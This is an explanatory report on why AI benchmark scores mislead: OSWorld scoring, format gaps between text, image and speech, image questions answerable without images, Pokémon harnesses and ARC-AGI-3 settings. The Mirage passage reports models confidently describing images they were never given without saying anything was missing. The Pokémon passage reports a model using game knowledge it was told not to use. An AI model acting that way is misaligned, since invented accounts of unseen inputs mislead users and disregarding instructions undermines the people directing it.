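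A simple pass or fail reveals little about a task this long, so the lab divided each one into checkpoints, about 27 on average, such as whether the amount is right and whether the receipt is attached. Scripts verify most of them, and a language model judges the rest, which make up 11.5% of the total score. The benchmark then produces two numbers:

partial score = average, over all tasks, of the share of checkpoints passed

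full completion = share of tasks with every checkpoint passed

The partial score gives some checkpoints more weight than others, and it can be much higher than the full completion rate. *OSWorld 2.0*, by Snorkel AI, which helped to develop the benchmark, gives Claude Opus 5 a partial score of 68.3% but a full completion rate of 31.4%. The last column in the table below is calculated from the other two. For Claude Opus 5, completed tasks contribute 31.4 points to the partial score. The other 36.9 points come from the 68.6% of tasks that it left unfinished, so it earned about 54% of the available credit on those.

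| Model | Partial score | Full completion | Partial score on unfinished tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9% | 18.2% | 38% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score, but Claude Opus 4.7 finished about 20 of the 108 tasks and GPT-5.5 finished only 14. Finishing matters for a task like an expense claim, because a claim with the right amount but no receipt earns most of the points even though the employer would send it back.

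Full completion has the opposite weakness, because a model that makes one small slip scores the same as one that does nothing. It can also make a small improvement in reliability look like a large gain in ability. If a model passed each of 27 checkpoints with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, it would complete about 25% of tasks. At 98%, it would complete about 58%. Real failures are less independent, since one misread instruction can make a model fail several checkpoints, so the effect is weaker but still present.

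Snorkel AI also lists a second run of Claude Opus 5 at the same effort setting, with a partial score of 77.7% and full completion of 44.3%. The leaderboard includes no explanation for the difference. Every effort level for this model appears twice, so the runs most likely used different releases of the benchmark. Steel.dev notes that the releases of 24 June and 8 August 2026 differ in tasks and grading.

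### Speed

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) found that early computer-use agents could take tens of minutes to do tasks that people finish in a few minutes. The agents spent most of that time calling the model to plan and to review its own work.

OpenAI's newer models are much faster. OpenAI reports that, in simulations of running time on OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra reached a partial score of 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Both runs used only the tasks that work without internet access. Both times are shorter than the 1.6 hours a skilled person needs for the median task in the full set, but the person finishes the task in that time, while the models left part of their work undone.

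A model can save time by sending several actions at once. In the spreadsheet example, it could send the click, the Shift-click and Ctrl+D together and then receive a single screenshot. With one action per turn, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 190 turns per OSWorld 2.0 task and completed 18.5% of the tasks. When XLANG Lab let it combine actions, it averaged 103 turns and completed 20.6%. But when actions are combined, a missed click doesn't show up until the whole batch has run.

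### OSWorld 2.1

In November 2026, Anthropic published scores on OSWorld 2.1. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.3%, Gemini 4 Carbon 81.5% and GPT-6 Astra 79.5%. These are partial scores on the offline tasks, like those OpenAI reported for version 2.0. Anthropic's page doesn't describe what changed from version 2.0, but earlier revisions of OSWorld fixed faulty tasks and checks, and this one probably did too.

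On version 2.1, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.3%, about ten points higher than GPT-6 Astra. Comparing that 89.3% with GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% on version 2.0 gives a gap of 17 points, but GPT-6 Astra scored seven points higher on 2.1, so much of that gap comes from the new version or the way the developers ran it.

Older results have similar problems. Steel.dev lists 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 on version 2.0, but Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading for that run. OpenAI states in the footnotes to its own table that it used the official settings for Claude models instead.

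A partial score of 89.3% also leaves the number of completed tasks uncertain. If Claude Fable 5.2 passed 54% of the checkpoints on its unfinished tasks, as Claude Opus 5 did in Snorkel AI's run, it completed about 77% of the tasks. If it passed 80% of those checkpoints, it completed only about 47% of the tasks.

### How much of the score comes from scripts

The spreadsheet task has a much shorter solution. A model can open a terminal (a window for typed commands) and run a few lines of Python that fill each empty cell with the value above it. This passes OSWorld's check because the saved file is the same.

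Epoch AI checked every task to see how often such a shortcut would work. About 15% of the tasks needed only a terminal. In another 30%, typed commands and Python scripts could replace much of the clicking. A model that improved only at programming could therefore score much higher on a test of computer use. This would be an access gain, in the terms used earlier, because text-only models could already write such scripts and lacked only a machine to run them on.

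On the official leaderboard that Epoch AI examined, systems with a tool for running code scored considerably higher than those limited to the screen. Systems without the tool could sometimes still use code instead of working through the screen. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 did this by installing a Python package for editing spreadsheets.

Later results partly answer the concern. Yutori lists Claude Fable 5's score of 86.0% in a category for models with no separate channel for code. Even if the model passed every task in Epoch AI's two groups, which make up about 45% of the total, it would have to pass about three quarters of the remaining tasks to reach 86%. Recent models must therefore also be good at using the screen, unless later edits to the tasks have greatly changed these proportions.

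OSWorld 2.0 emphasizes graphical programs more, but models still often use scripts. In one run of each model, XLANG Lab found that GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to other programs, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between these methods and the screen. Bypassing the screen can also cause errors. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the contents of a spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new rows below.

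### Finding the button and finishing the job

ScreenSpot-Pro tests only whether a model can locate things on a screen, not whether it can plan or recover from mistakes. The model receives a screenshot of professional software and a description of a target, often a tiny icon, and must identify where to click. OpenAI reports scores of 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.3% for Claude Fable 5, all without tools.

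GPT-6 Astra missed about two thirds fewer targets than GPT-5.6 Sol. On OSWorld 2.0, the shortfall from full credit fell by only a fifth, from 34.3 to 27.4 points. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks use different tasks, but poor aim was probably not GPT-5.6 Sol's main limitation.

Specialising in graphical interfaces can still help smaller models a great deal. Wizwand lists a score of 52.3% on OSWorld-Verified for GUI-OWL-1.5-8B, which is specialised in this way, and 38.1% for the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, which has almost thirty times as many parameters. Differences in harness may account for some of the gap, but the gain from specialisation still looks large. A higher OSWorld score therefore need not come from a more generally capable model.

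The strongest models still misclick. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals so that researchers can see where a run goes wrong. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this measure, and clicking errors were among the main failures across models.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Qian (2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. About 23 of these verdicts were wrong. In 16 cases the checker had rejected a valid solution, and in seven the task was broken. In the genuine failures, models more often planned badly or failed to check their work than clicked in the wrong place.

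XLANG Lab describes the same pattern on longer tasks. In the purchasing task, a chat message changes the rules while the model is working, and the model often keeps following the old ones. No model spent more than 7% of its effort on correcting mistakes. A model that drops a constraint halfway through an expense claim might well do the same in a long written report, so an improvement here is more likely to help with other kinds of work. OSWorld can't confirm that because it has no matching text-only tasks.

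Persistence depends partly on the harness. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.7 completes 4.6% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks when limited to 150 steps, with one action per step, and 13.9% when limited to 500. GPT-5.5 completes 13% at either limit. It averages only about 95 turns per task, so it usually stops long before it runs out of steps, leaving the work unfinished.

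## Experiments that give the same question as text, image or speech

Researchers can test whether a model struggles with the input format or with the problem itself by giving it the same exam question or maths problem as text and as an image or a recording. OSWorld can't separate trouble with the screen from trouble with the task. If the model scores lower on the image or recording than on the text, it may have a skill that it can't fully use in that format, and closing that format gap would be an access gain.

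The drop can also come from converting the question to another format, because the conversion can change the question. A picture of a playing card has to show a particular card, even where the text just says "card", and a recording of a maths problem turns symbols into words.

### Pictures in place of words

For *TokenSwap*, researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Google DeepMind started with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Gemini 2.0 Flash picked out words that a picture could show, such as "cards" or "gas tank". Gemini then generated a picture of each, and the researchers replaced each word in the sentence with its picture.

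The researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash to filter the results. Each picture had to fit the meaning of the word in its sentence. To ensure that the words mattered, the researchers kept a question only if Gemini answered it correctly with the words and wrongly without them. Gemini also had to answer correctly when captions replaced the pictures. This left 1,516 questions with an average of 4.6 pictures each.

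All 42 models tested did worse with pictures. The drops ranged from 4.2 to 47.4 points and averaged 19.6. For nine models, the average drop was 13.5 points on questions with one picture and about 20 on questions with more, so most of the loss came with the first picture.

Two controls used the same nine models. One restored the words and added blank white images, to see whether the extra image tokens alone hurt performance. The other replaced each word with an image of the word itself.

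| Model | Text only | Text plus blank images | Images of the words | Pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 98.3% | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5% | 93.5% | 91.7% | 88.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 88.9% | 89.0% | 87.6% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 70.7% | 71.4% | 69.0% | 52.3% |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 71.0% | 70.2% | 31.5% | 30.1% |

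Blank images made almost no difference. LLaVA-OV-7B, an older open model, did badly as soon as it had to read words from an image. The stronger models read the words well and lost most of their points only when they had to work out what a picture showed.

Unclear pictures may account for part of that loss. Two people looked at 213 of the pictures and chose the intended concept from four options, getting 92.0% and 89.2% right. If people misjudge about one picture in ten, roughly a third of the questions would contain at least one such picture. The real share is probably lower, because the mistakes clustered in technical subjects and the rest of the sentence helps people work out what a picture means. But the wrong options were often easy to rule out, so the two scores overstate how clear the pictures are. A person who took the whole test in pictures might also lose a few points, so a gap of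 six points for Claude Opus 4.6 is weak evidence of a fault in the model.

The size of the smallest gaps also depends on how the researchers built the test. When they used GPT-5-mini instead of Gemini for the main filters, the gap for Gemini 3 Flash rose from 4.2 to 7.7 points, but the ranking of the nine models stayed the same. Using photographs from an existing collection instead of generated pictures lowered scores by another 4.6 points, probably because the photographs contained more irrelevant detail.

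Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, lost 10.1 points on average, against 25.5 for the others. The ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-4B lost 18.4 points, and the reasoning version lost 10.9. Asking the ordinary version to think step by step widened its gap by about three points. A reasoning model may use the rest of the question to work out what an unclear picture shows, but the experiment doesn't test this. Among open models, a tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gap only 2.8 points smaller.

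### Text shown as an image

*Reading, Not Thinking* shows models the text itself as an image, which avoids the problem of unclear pictures. It tests GPT-5.2 and six open models on seven benchmarks. The table gives results for five of the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The last column shows each model's score when it answers from its own transcription of the image.

| Model | Text | Image | Own transcription |
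| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 68.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3% | 95.3% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1% | 94.9% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 94.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 87.9% |

Three of these models had almost no gap, while Qwen3-VL-8B lost 63 points. It could evidently read the problems, since it solved 94.8% of them from its own transcriptions. On MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the losses were under nine points, except that InternVL3-8B lost 26 on MMLU.

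Scores also depend on where the image comes from. On questions about scientific papers, all five models tested did better with images of the real PDF pages than with plain text, with GPT-5.2 rising from 51.9% to 77.3%. The researchers suggest that developers train these models on large numbers of documents, so real pages resemble the training data more than black text on a blank canvas does. But with screenshots of Wikipedia articles, GPT-5.2 fell from 97.5% to 71.7%. The choice of font alone could change a score by up to 47 points, and fonts that imitate handwriting lowered scores the most.

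To find out why scores fell, the researchers sorted 4,195 wrong answers into categories. GPT-5.2 proposed the categories, and people reviewed every change. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of the mistakes with text and 16.7% with images, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. Answers were also much shorter with images. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, averaged 618 characters for text questions and 32 for image questions. A model can state a result in 32 characters but can't work through a calculation with several steps.

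Qwen2.5-VL-32B's results on GSM8K support this explanation. The model solved 94.9% of the problems when the image contained both the instruction and the problem, but only 4.5% when the instruction was typed text and the image contained only the problem. It had to read the problem from an image both times, so difficulty reading images can't explain the drop. More likely, the typed instruction with an attached image resembled the visual questions in its training, which usually have answers of a word or two.

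The researchers then tried to correct the habit. They ran each model on the text problems, kept the worked solutions that reached the right answer, and paired each one with the image of its problem. They then trained the model to write that solution when given the image, adjusting only a small set of added parameters in the language model and leaving the image encoder unchanged.

After the training, Qwen3-VL-8B's score from images rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, while its score from text stayed at about 94%. InternVL3-8B's gap on GSM8K shrank from 35.5 points to 0.2. When the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B only on MMLU questions, its GSM8K gap still fell from 63 points to nine. MMLU contains few sums like those in GSM8K, so the model apparently learned a general habit of working through problems in images.

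Lau and colleagues, by contrast, found that answer length did not explain the gap in their tests. The two results are compatible, because Lau and colleagues told models to reason in every version of a problem. With that instruction, Qwen3-VL-8B lost only about five points on a set of competition maths problems, far less than the 63 points it lost on the easier GSM8K. Short answers probably explain the very large gaps, and a smaller gap remains when the model writes out its reasoning.

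Lau and colleagues' transcription test showed that misreading does not explain the remaining gap. They also point out that 92% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers followed a correct transcription. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model transcribed 97% of all the problems correctly, so nearly all its mistakes would follow a correct transcription whatever their cause.

In November 2026, Lau and colleagues reported that three stronger models each lost two or three points on the maths problems and more on GPQA.

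| Model | Maths, text | Maths, image | GPQA, text | GPQA, image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.9% | 93.8% | 82.0% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.7% | 94.0% | 76.1% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.0% | 94.2% | 73.9% | 65.6% |

The loss in maths may be small partly because the test is easy, since a model that solves 97% of the problems could reason somewhat worse and still solve most of them. But hard questions don't always produce a large gap. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, GPT-5.2 lost only about one point on GPQA.

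### Spoken questions

A fair test of speech gives one model the same questions in spoken and written form. In *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this with two multiple-choice tests, one on academic subjects and one on elementary science. They also trained two of the models to handle spoken questions better. The table gives the average score across the two tests.

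| Model | Written | Spoken | Written, after training | Spoken, after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini-Audio | 85.7% | 78.9% | Not trained | Not trained |
| Phi-4-MM | 78.4% | 63.2% | 83.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 76.2% | 71.3% | 78.6% | 76.8% |

The training used about 10,000 questions read aloud by speech software. It rewarded a model for correct answers, and gave it an extra reward when its internal vectors and final answer to the spoken question resembled those from a correct attempt at the written one. The researchers left the audio encoder unchanged, so the improvement came from how the language model used the sound. The gap between written and spoken scores fell from 15 points to 4 for Phi-4-MM, and from 5 to 2 for Qwen2.5-Omni. Written scores rose too, so some of the rise in spoken scores came from better answering in general.

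Wang and colleagues found that speech models answered fewer questions correctly than a two-step system, in which a transcription program passes its text to the same language model. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 71.3% when listening directly, while the two-step system using its underlying language model scored 75.6%. For Phi-4-MM the difference was ten points. As with text in images, the models did worse with the raw input than with text. If only the words of a question mattered, the two systems should do equally well. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) makes the stricter prediction that they will get the same individual questions right and wrong.

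The loss varies widely by task. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested four open speech models, and all of them did worse on spoken questions than on written ones. On a set of reasoning puzzles, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 72.7% from text and 59.9% from speech. Most of that difference came from puzzles in which people say whether others are lying and the model must work out who is telling the truth. On those, its score fell from 89.6% to 52.0%, barely above chance. On navigation puzzles, it scored 58.0% from both text and speech.

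Hsu and colleagues also compared the model's internal vectors for the speech and text versions. The vectors were similar in the middle layers. In the last layers, which determine its answer, the model often favoured the correct option more strongly with one input than with the other. It can therefore give different answers to the two versions even when their middle-layer vectors are similar.

Speech does better than text when the sound itself matters. On a test in which tone, stress or background noise can affect the answer, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34 points higher with the recording than with text alone. Some of that advantage came from how the model formatted its answers.

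The gap can look far larger when the text and speech scores come from different models. In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) turned 2,931 questions from text benchmarks into speech. On competition maths, GPT-5 solved 74.8% from text, while OpenAI's voice model GPT-realtime solved 6.1%. But GPT-4o, an older text model, solved only 10.4% of the same problems from text, so most of the 69-point difference is probably due to GPT-5 being a stronger model with time to reason. Lin and colleagues say their comparison can't isolate the effect of speech. It does describe what users got in 2025, when talking to an assistant also meant using a weaker model.

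### Image benchmarks without the images

Reported vision scores can overstate how well a model uses images, because a model can often answer an image question without the image. The wording may reveal the answer, or general knowledge may be enough. Researchers can measure this by asking the same questions without the images.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six image and video benchmarks without providing any images. The models kept on average 70–80% of their normal scores, and their answers seldom mentioned that anything was missing. In a separate test, also without images, frontier models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time.

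Lucky guesses inflate the 70–80% figure. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without them, so it kept 63% of its score. Random guessing among four options would give 25%. Counting only the points above that level, GPT-5.1 kept about 45%, which is still a lot for a test of vision.

A model can score well on an image benchmark using only patterns in the questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every frontier model they compared, and beat radiologists by more than ten points on average. Because it had only learned patterns in that benchmark's questions and answers, it would be useless for interpreting a patient's X-ray.

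Models can also answer many image questions outside medicine without seeing the image. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) checked 18 popular image benchmarks with five smaller models. Without the pictures, the models still answered 66.7% of questions correctly on AI2D, a test about science diagrams. Across all 18 benchmarks, the researchers discarded 41% of the questions as answerable from text. *DatBench* (2026) found that multiple-choice options also help models. When models had to write their own answers to the AI2D questions, their average score fell from 77.6% to 40.5%, though open answers are also harder to mark.

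A score on an image benchmark can rise without any improvement in vision. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports a similar effect on VideoMME, a test of video understanding. Without the videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 41.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 53.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 58.2%. Better knowledge and better guessing accounted for that gain of about 17 points. For the same reason, a text-only model may score well on an image benchmark before its developer adds image input, in which case its score afterwards is a poor measure of what the new input contributed.

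Removing the questions that models can answer without the image is a good remedy, but the new scores need careful interpretation. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which was about three quarters of each benchmark. GPT-5.1's score then fell from 76.0% to 67.1% on MMMU-Pro, and from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA, a test of questions about microscope images.

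The MicroVQA questions have five options, so 15.4% is worse than random guessing. This is probably because the filter keeps questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer. The filtered score therefore understates what GPT-5.1 can see, while the original score overstates it. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the filtered scores only to compare the models used in the filtering.

Rankings are more stable than scores, at least when the models differ widely in strength. Yuan and colleagues ranked 27 models in almost the same order before and after removing questions that were answerable from text, too easy or faulty. Asadi and colleagues found that the order changed on two of three benchmarks, but they compared only three models, all of similar strength.

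### A fault of input, or a skill tied to text

A format gap may come from a fault in how a model handles an input, which a little training can remove, or the model may have learned the skill in a form that works fully only with text. Measuring how much training it takes to close the gap, and how far the improvement spreads, helps distinguish these explanations.

When models do worse on text shown as an image, the evidence suggests that the problem is in how they process the input. A short round of training on the model's own solutions nearly removed a 63-point gap, and training on one kind of question helped with another. It would be hard to teach a model new maths this way. Lau and colleagues also found that training only on images of typed problems improved scores on real diagrams and charts, so the benefit isn't limited to reading typed text.

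Speech looks similar, although the small gaps that remained after training, two and four points, were measured only on fairly easy multiple-choice tests. Wang and colleagues did not train on anything like the liar puzzles, where speech lowered performance the most. A long chain of statements may need a closer connection between the sound and the model's reasoning than their method provides.

The gap is harder to close for pictures of objects. *TokenSwap* trained Qwen2-VL-7B on about 117,000 examples with pictures in place of words. This left a gap of 16.7 points, compared with 26.8 after training on the same examples as plain text and 23.2 with neither kind of training. Training on images of words did not help with pictures of objects. Most of the stronger models' drop in score came when a picture of the object replaced an image of the word, so their main weakness is probably in recognising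 what the picture shows. The results therefore don't show that the reasoning skill was tied to text, and better recognition would be a gain in one specific skill rather than in general capability.

None of this shows that closing a format gap makes a model better at text problems. In most cases, text scores stayed roughly the same after the training, and where they rose, the extra practice could explain it. Whether adding images or speech during a model's main training improves its other abilities is a separate question.

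The results may not apply to GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, which are too new for these studies. *TokenSwap* covers GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and Lau and colleagues tested Gemini 3.6 Flash. The three newer models probably have small gaps on ordinary questions, given how little the best earlier models lost, but a gap of several points is plausible on very hard ones. The speech results are older still and come mostly from small open models, so they are weak evidence about current voice products such as GPT-Live. The problem with image benchmarks is the most likely to persist, because models have become better at answering without the images as their knowledge has grown.

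## Experiments that switch an ability on or off in the same model

Researchers can also leave the questions unchanged and test one model twice, with and without an ability such as image input, a tool or part of the harness. Because both runs use the same trained model, the difference in results can include access gains and specific gains but not transfer.

The share of questions that need the ability still limits how much the total score can change. If one question in ten needs an image and the success rate on those questions rises from 40% to 70%, the score on the whole exam rises by only three points.

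### GPT-4's exam scores with and without images

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes an early comparison of this kind. It lists GPT-4's exam results with and without vision, and most exams have nearly identical results either way.

| Exam | Without vision | With vision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform Bar Exam (law) | 298 of 400 | 298 of 400 |
| SAT reading and writing | 710 of 800 | 710 of 800 |
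| SAT maths | 700 of 800 | 710 of 800 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 161 of 180 | 163 of 180 |
| GRE quantitative (graduate admission) | 157 of 170 | 163 of 170 |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 87 of 150 | 87 of 150 |
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 38 of 60 | 36 of 60 |

The bar exam has no images, so its two scores had to match. Most of the other exams rely mainly on text. SAT section scores move in steps of ten, so the rise in maths is the smallest possible. The fall of two points out of 60 in chemistry could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 may also have answered some picture questions from their wording alone, as later models did in the tests by Asadi and colleagues.

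The GRE score changed the most. Six points took GPT-4 from about the 62nd to the 80th percentile of human test takers, a jump that looks large mainly because many people score close together in that range. OpenAI found that 35% of the GRE questions had appeared in the training data. Using only the remaining questions, it estimated a smaller rise, from 161 to 165.

In the mathematics part of Brazil's university admission exam, 43% of the questions require the student to understand an image. *Evaluating GPT-4's Vision Capabilities on Brazilian University Admission Exams* (2023) tested GPT-4 Turbo with Vision on this part without the images, with them, and with written captions in their place.

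| Mathematics exam | No images | Images | Captions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 54.55% | 61.36% | 61.36% |
| 2023 | 54.55% | 65.91% | 75.00% |

These percentages fit an exam of 44 questions, about 19 of which would need an image. On the 2023 exam, the images therefore added five correct answers and the captions added nine. GPT-4 evidently had the mathematical skill to answer more questions than it could from the images, so the rise looks like an incomplete access gain, although the captions may have supplied part of the solutions.

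### Pokémon with more help and with less

The harness matters more in a video game than in an exam, because a game requires thousands of connected decisions instead of answers to separate questions. Since early 2025, developers have livestreamed language models playing Pokémon, a series of Game Boy games in which the player explores towns and caves, solves puzzles and wins battles to earn badges.

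The early harnesses gave Claude a lot of help. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the programmer qingze describes a starter harness that Anthropic's David Hershey published. It sends Claude each screenshot with text from the game's memory, such as the player's coordinates, money and team. The livestreamed version added a store of notes, a second copy of Claude that criticised the first one's notes, and a navigation tool.

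| Model and game | What the harness added to the screenshots | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Red | Marks on walkable tiles, memory files | Stuck in a late cave for months |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Red | The same, plus a zoom tool and saved screenshots | Finished in May 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5, FireRed | No maps, navigation aids or game data | Finished, as announced in June 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5, FireRed in Chinese (qingze's run) | The model's own notes and summaries | First badge after 1,785 turns |

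Opus 4.6 got stuck in Pokemon at a puzzle that requires pushing boulders onto switches. According to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Opus 4.6 couldn't see the switches, while Opus 4.7 could see them even without the new zoom tool. A commenter who had watched the runs disagreed, saying Opus 4.6 had noticed the odd-looking tile but dismissed it as decoration, which would be a failure of reasoning. Nobody reran Opus 4.6 with the new tools, so the runs don't show how much the tools helped.

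Anthropic reported that earlier Claude models struggled with Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, even when the harness gave them extra tools, while Fable 5 finished it from raw screenshots. This isn't a true on-off test, because Anthropic changed the model and the harness together. But having fewer tools should have made the game harder for Fable 5, so the improvement most likely came from the model. GPT-5.6 Sol has also finished FireRed with a vision-only harness.

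Removing help can show more than adding it. A model that crosses a cave without a route-finding program has found the way itself, whereas the program may have done the hard part for a model that uses one. Disappointing results with a new tool are also hard to interpret, because the tool may be useless or the model may use it badly. In *Running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and o3 on Pokémon Red*, the experimenter let models attach permanent labels to places on the map. Claude stopped forgetting that it had already seen the Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, but the overall benefit was marginal.

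A model can also succeed without help because it remembers the game. Qingze built a harness with only two tools, one for pressing buttons and one for rewriting a page of notes. Fable 5 had instructions not to rely on what it knew about Pokémon, but 141 turns before the game first gave it "Oak's Parcel", it wrote down that it would have to collect that item. On Pokémon Crystal, a less familiar game, the same model and harness never got past an early route in 763 turns, including restarts.

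Each game was run only once, but the results suggest that much of Fable 5's progress in FireRed came from remembering the route and using the screen to follow it. Memory is less likely to explain why Fable 5 did better than earlier Claude models, since those also referred to facts from walkthroughs. The FireRed result is good evidence that Claude got better at playing from screenshots, but it does little to show that Claude could explore an unfamiliar world that way.

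Anthropic also tested the effect of memory files on two models playing Slay the Spire, a card game. The files improved Fable 5's performance three times more than Claude Opus 4.8's. The effect of adding a tool therefore depends partly on how well the model uses it, and a tool that barely helps one model may help its successor a lot.

### Two settings on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from ARC Prize, an organisation that develops tests of general intelligence. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed. Models receive each frame as text, so image input doesn't affect their scores.

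OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra lists 99.9% for that model and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models played under different conditions, because OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra with a harness that changes two settings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains what they do:

- Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next. The standard harness deletes it after every action and keeps only the moves and some brief notes, so the model has to work out the game again each time.
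- Compaction summarises the history when it becomes too long. The standard harness drops the oldest messages once the history passes 175,000 characters.

Suppose a model discovers on its tenth move that touching a blue square rotates a wall. In the standard harness, it will still have this rule at move 200 only if it wrote it in its notes and those notes are still in the history.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

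| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Both settings changed | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

With the standard harness, the best score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. That rise accounts for about 55 of the 92 points between the two scores in OpenAI's table, and the changed settings account for the other 37. The newer model was much better at these games, but by less than the gap in the table.

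Neither organisation reports a score for retained reasoning or compaction alone. OpenAI tried retained reasoning first and noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol spent less time on each action and followed more coherent strategies. It then added compaction, which raised the score further and used fewer tokens. With both changes, its published score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

In the "None" row, the model does no private reasoning and so has little to retain, yet its score rose by 61.5 points. This suggests that compaction matters a great deal, unless the two harnesses also differ in some other way. Separating the effects properly would require two more runs, each with only one of the settings switched on.

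Oddly, the model also scored lower at low effort than at none with the standard harness, which keeps the model's visible notes but deletes its private reasoning. One possible reason is that the model writes its plans in the notes when it has no private reasoning, but leaves more of them in the deleted reasoning at low effort.

OpenAI argues that a fair test should use a model the way its developer trained and sells it. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without company-specific settings makes comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. The higher score is the better guide to whether GPT-6 Astra can work out the games, because neither setting gives the model any information about a game beyond what it has already seen. The lower score also depends on how well the model chooses what to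 write down, which is a useful but separate skill.

A harness that runs code can contribute more directly. In another ARC Prize test, GPT-6 Astra could write and run programs, and for one maze game it built a route finder, a combat solver and a tool that predicted the guards' movements. ARC Prize credits that result to the model and its tools together. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar jump for Claude Opus 5, from an official 30.16% to 99.95% with the company's own harness. The company was testing its own product, and the result means less if it used the 25 public games, which anyone can practise on.

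### Charts and exams with and without tools

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, has some of the cleanest recent comparisons. It gives scores with and without tools on several tests of reading images and documents. With tools, the model could open the file, run Python programs on it and crop the image to enlarge a detail. Claude Mythos Preview is the older model.

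| Test | Mythos Preview, no tools | Mythos Preview, tools | Mythos 5, no tools | Mythos 5, tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CharXiv Reasoning (scientific charts) | 86.2% | 92.5% | 88.9% | 93.5% |
| ChartMuseum (varied charts) | 80.7% | 92.2% | 85.9% | 93.2% |
| ChartQAPro (charts and dashboards) | 71.2% | 73.6% | 71.6% | 72.9% |
| FigQA (biology figures) | 82.4% | 89.3% | 88.9% | 90.7% |
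| ScreenSpot-Pro (finding items on a screen) | 79.3% | 93.0% | 87.3% | 90.7% |
| GDP.pdf (long professional documents) | 70.3% | 85.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% |

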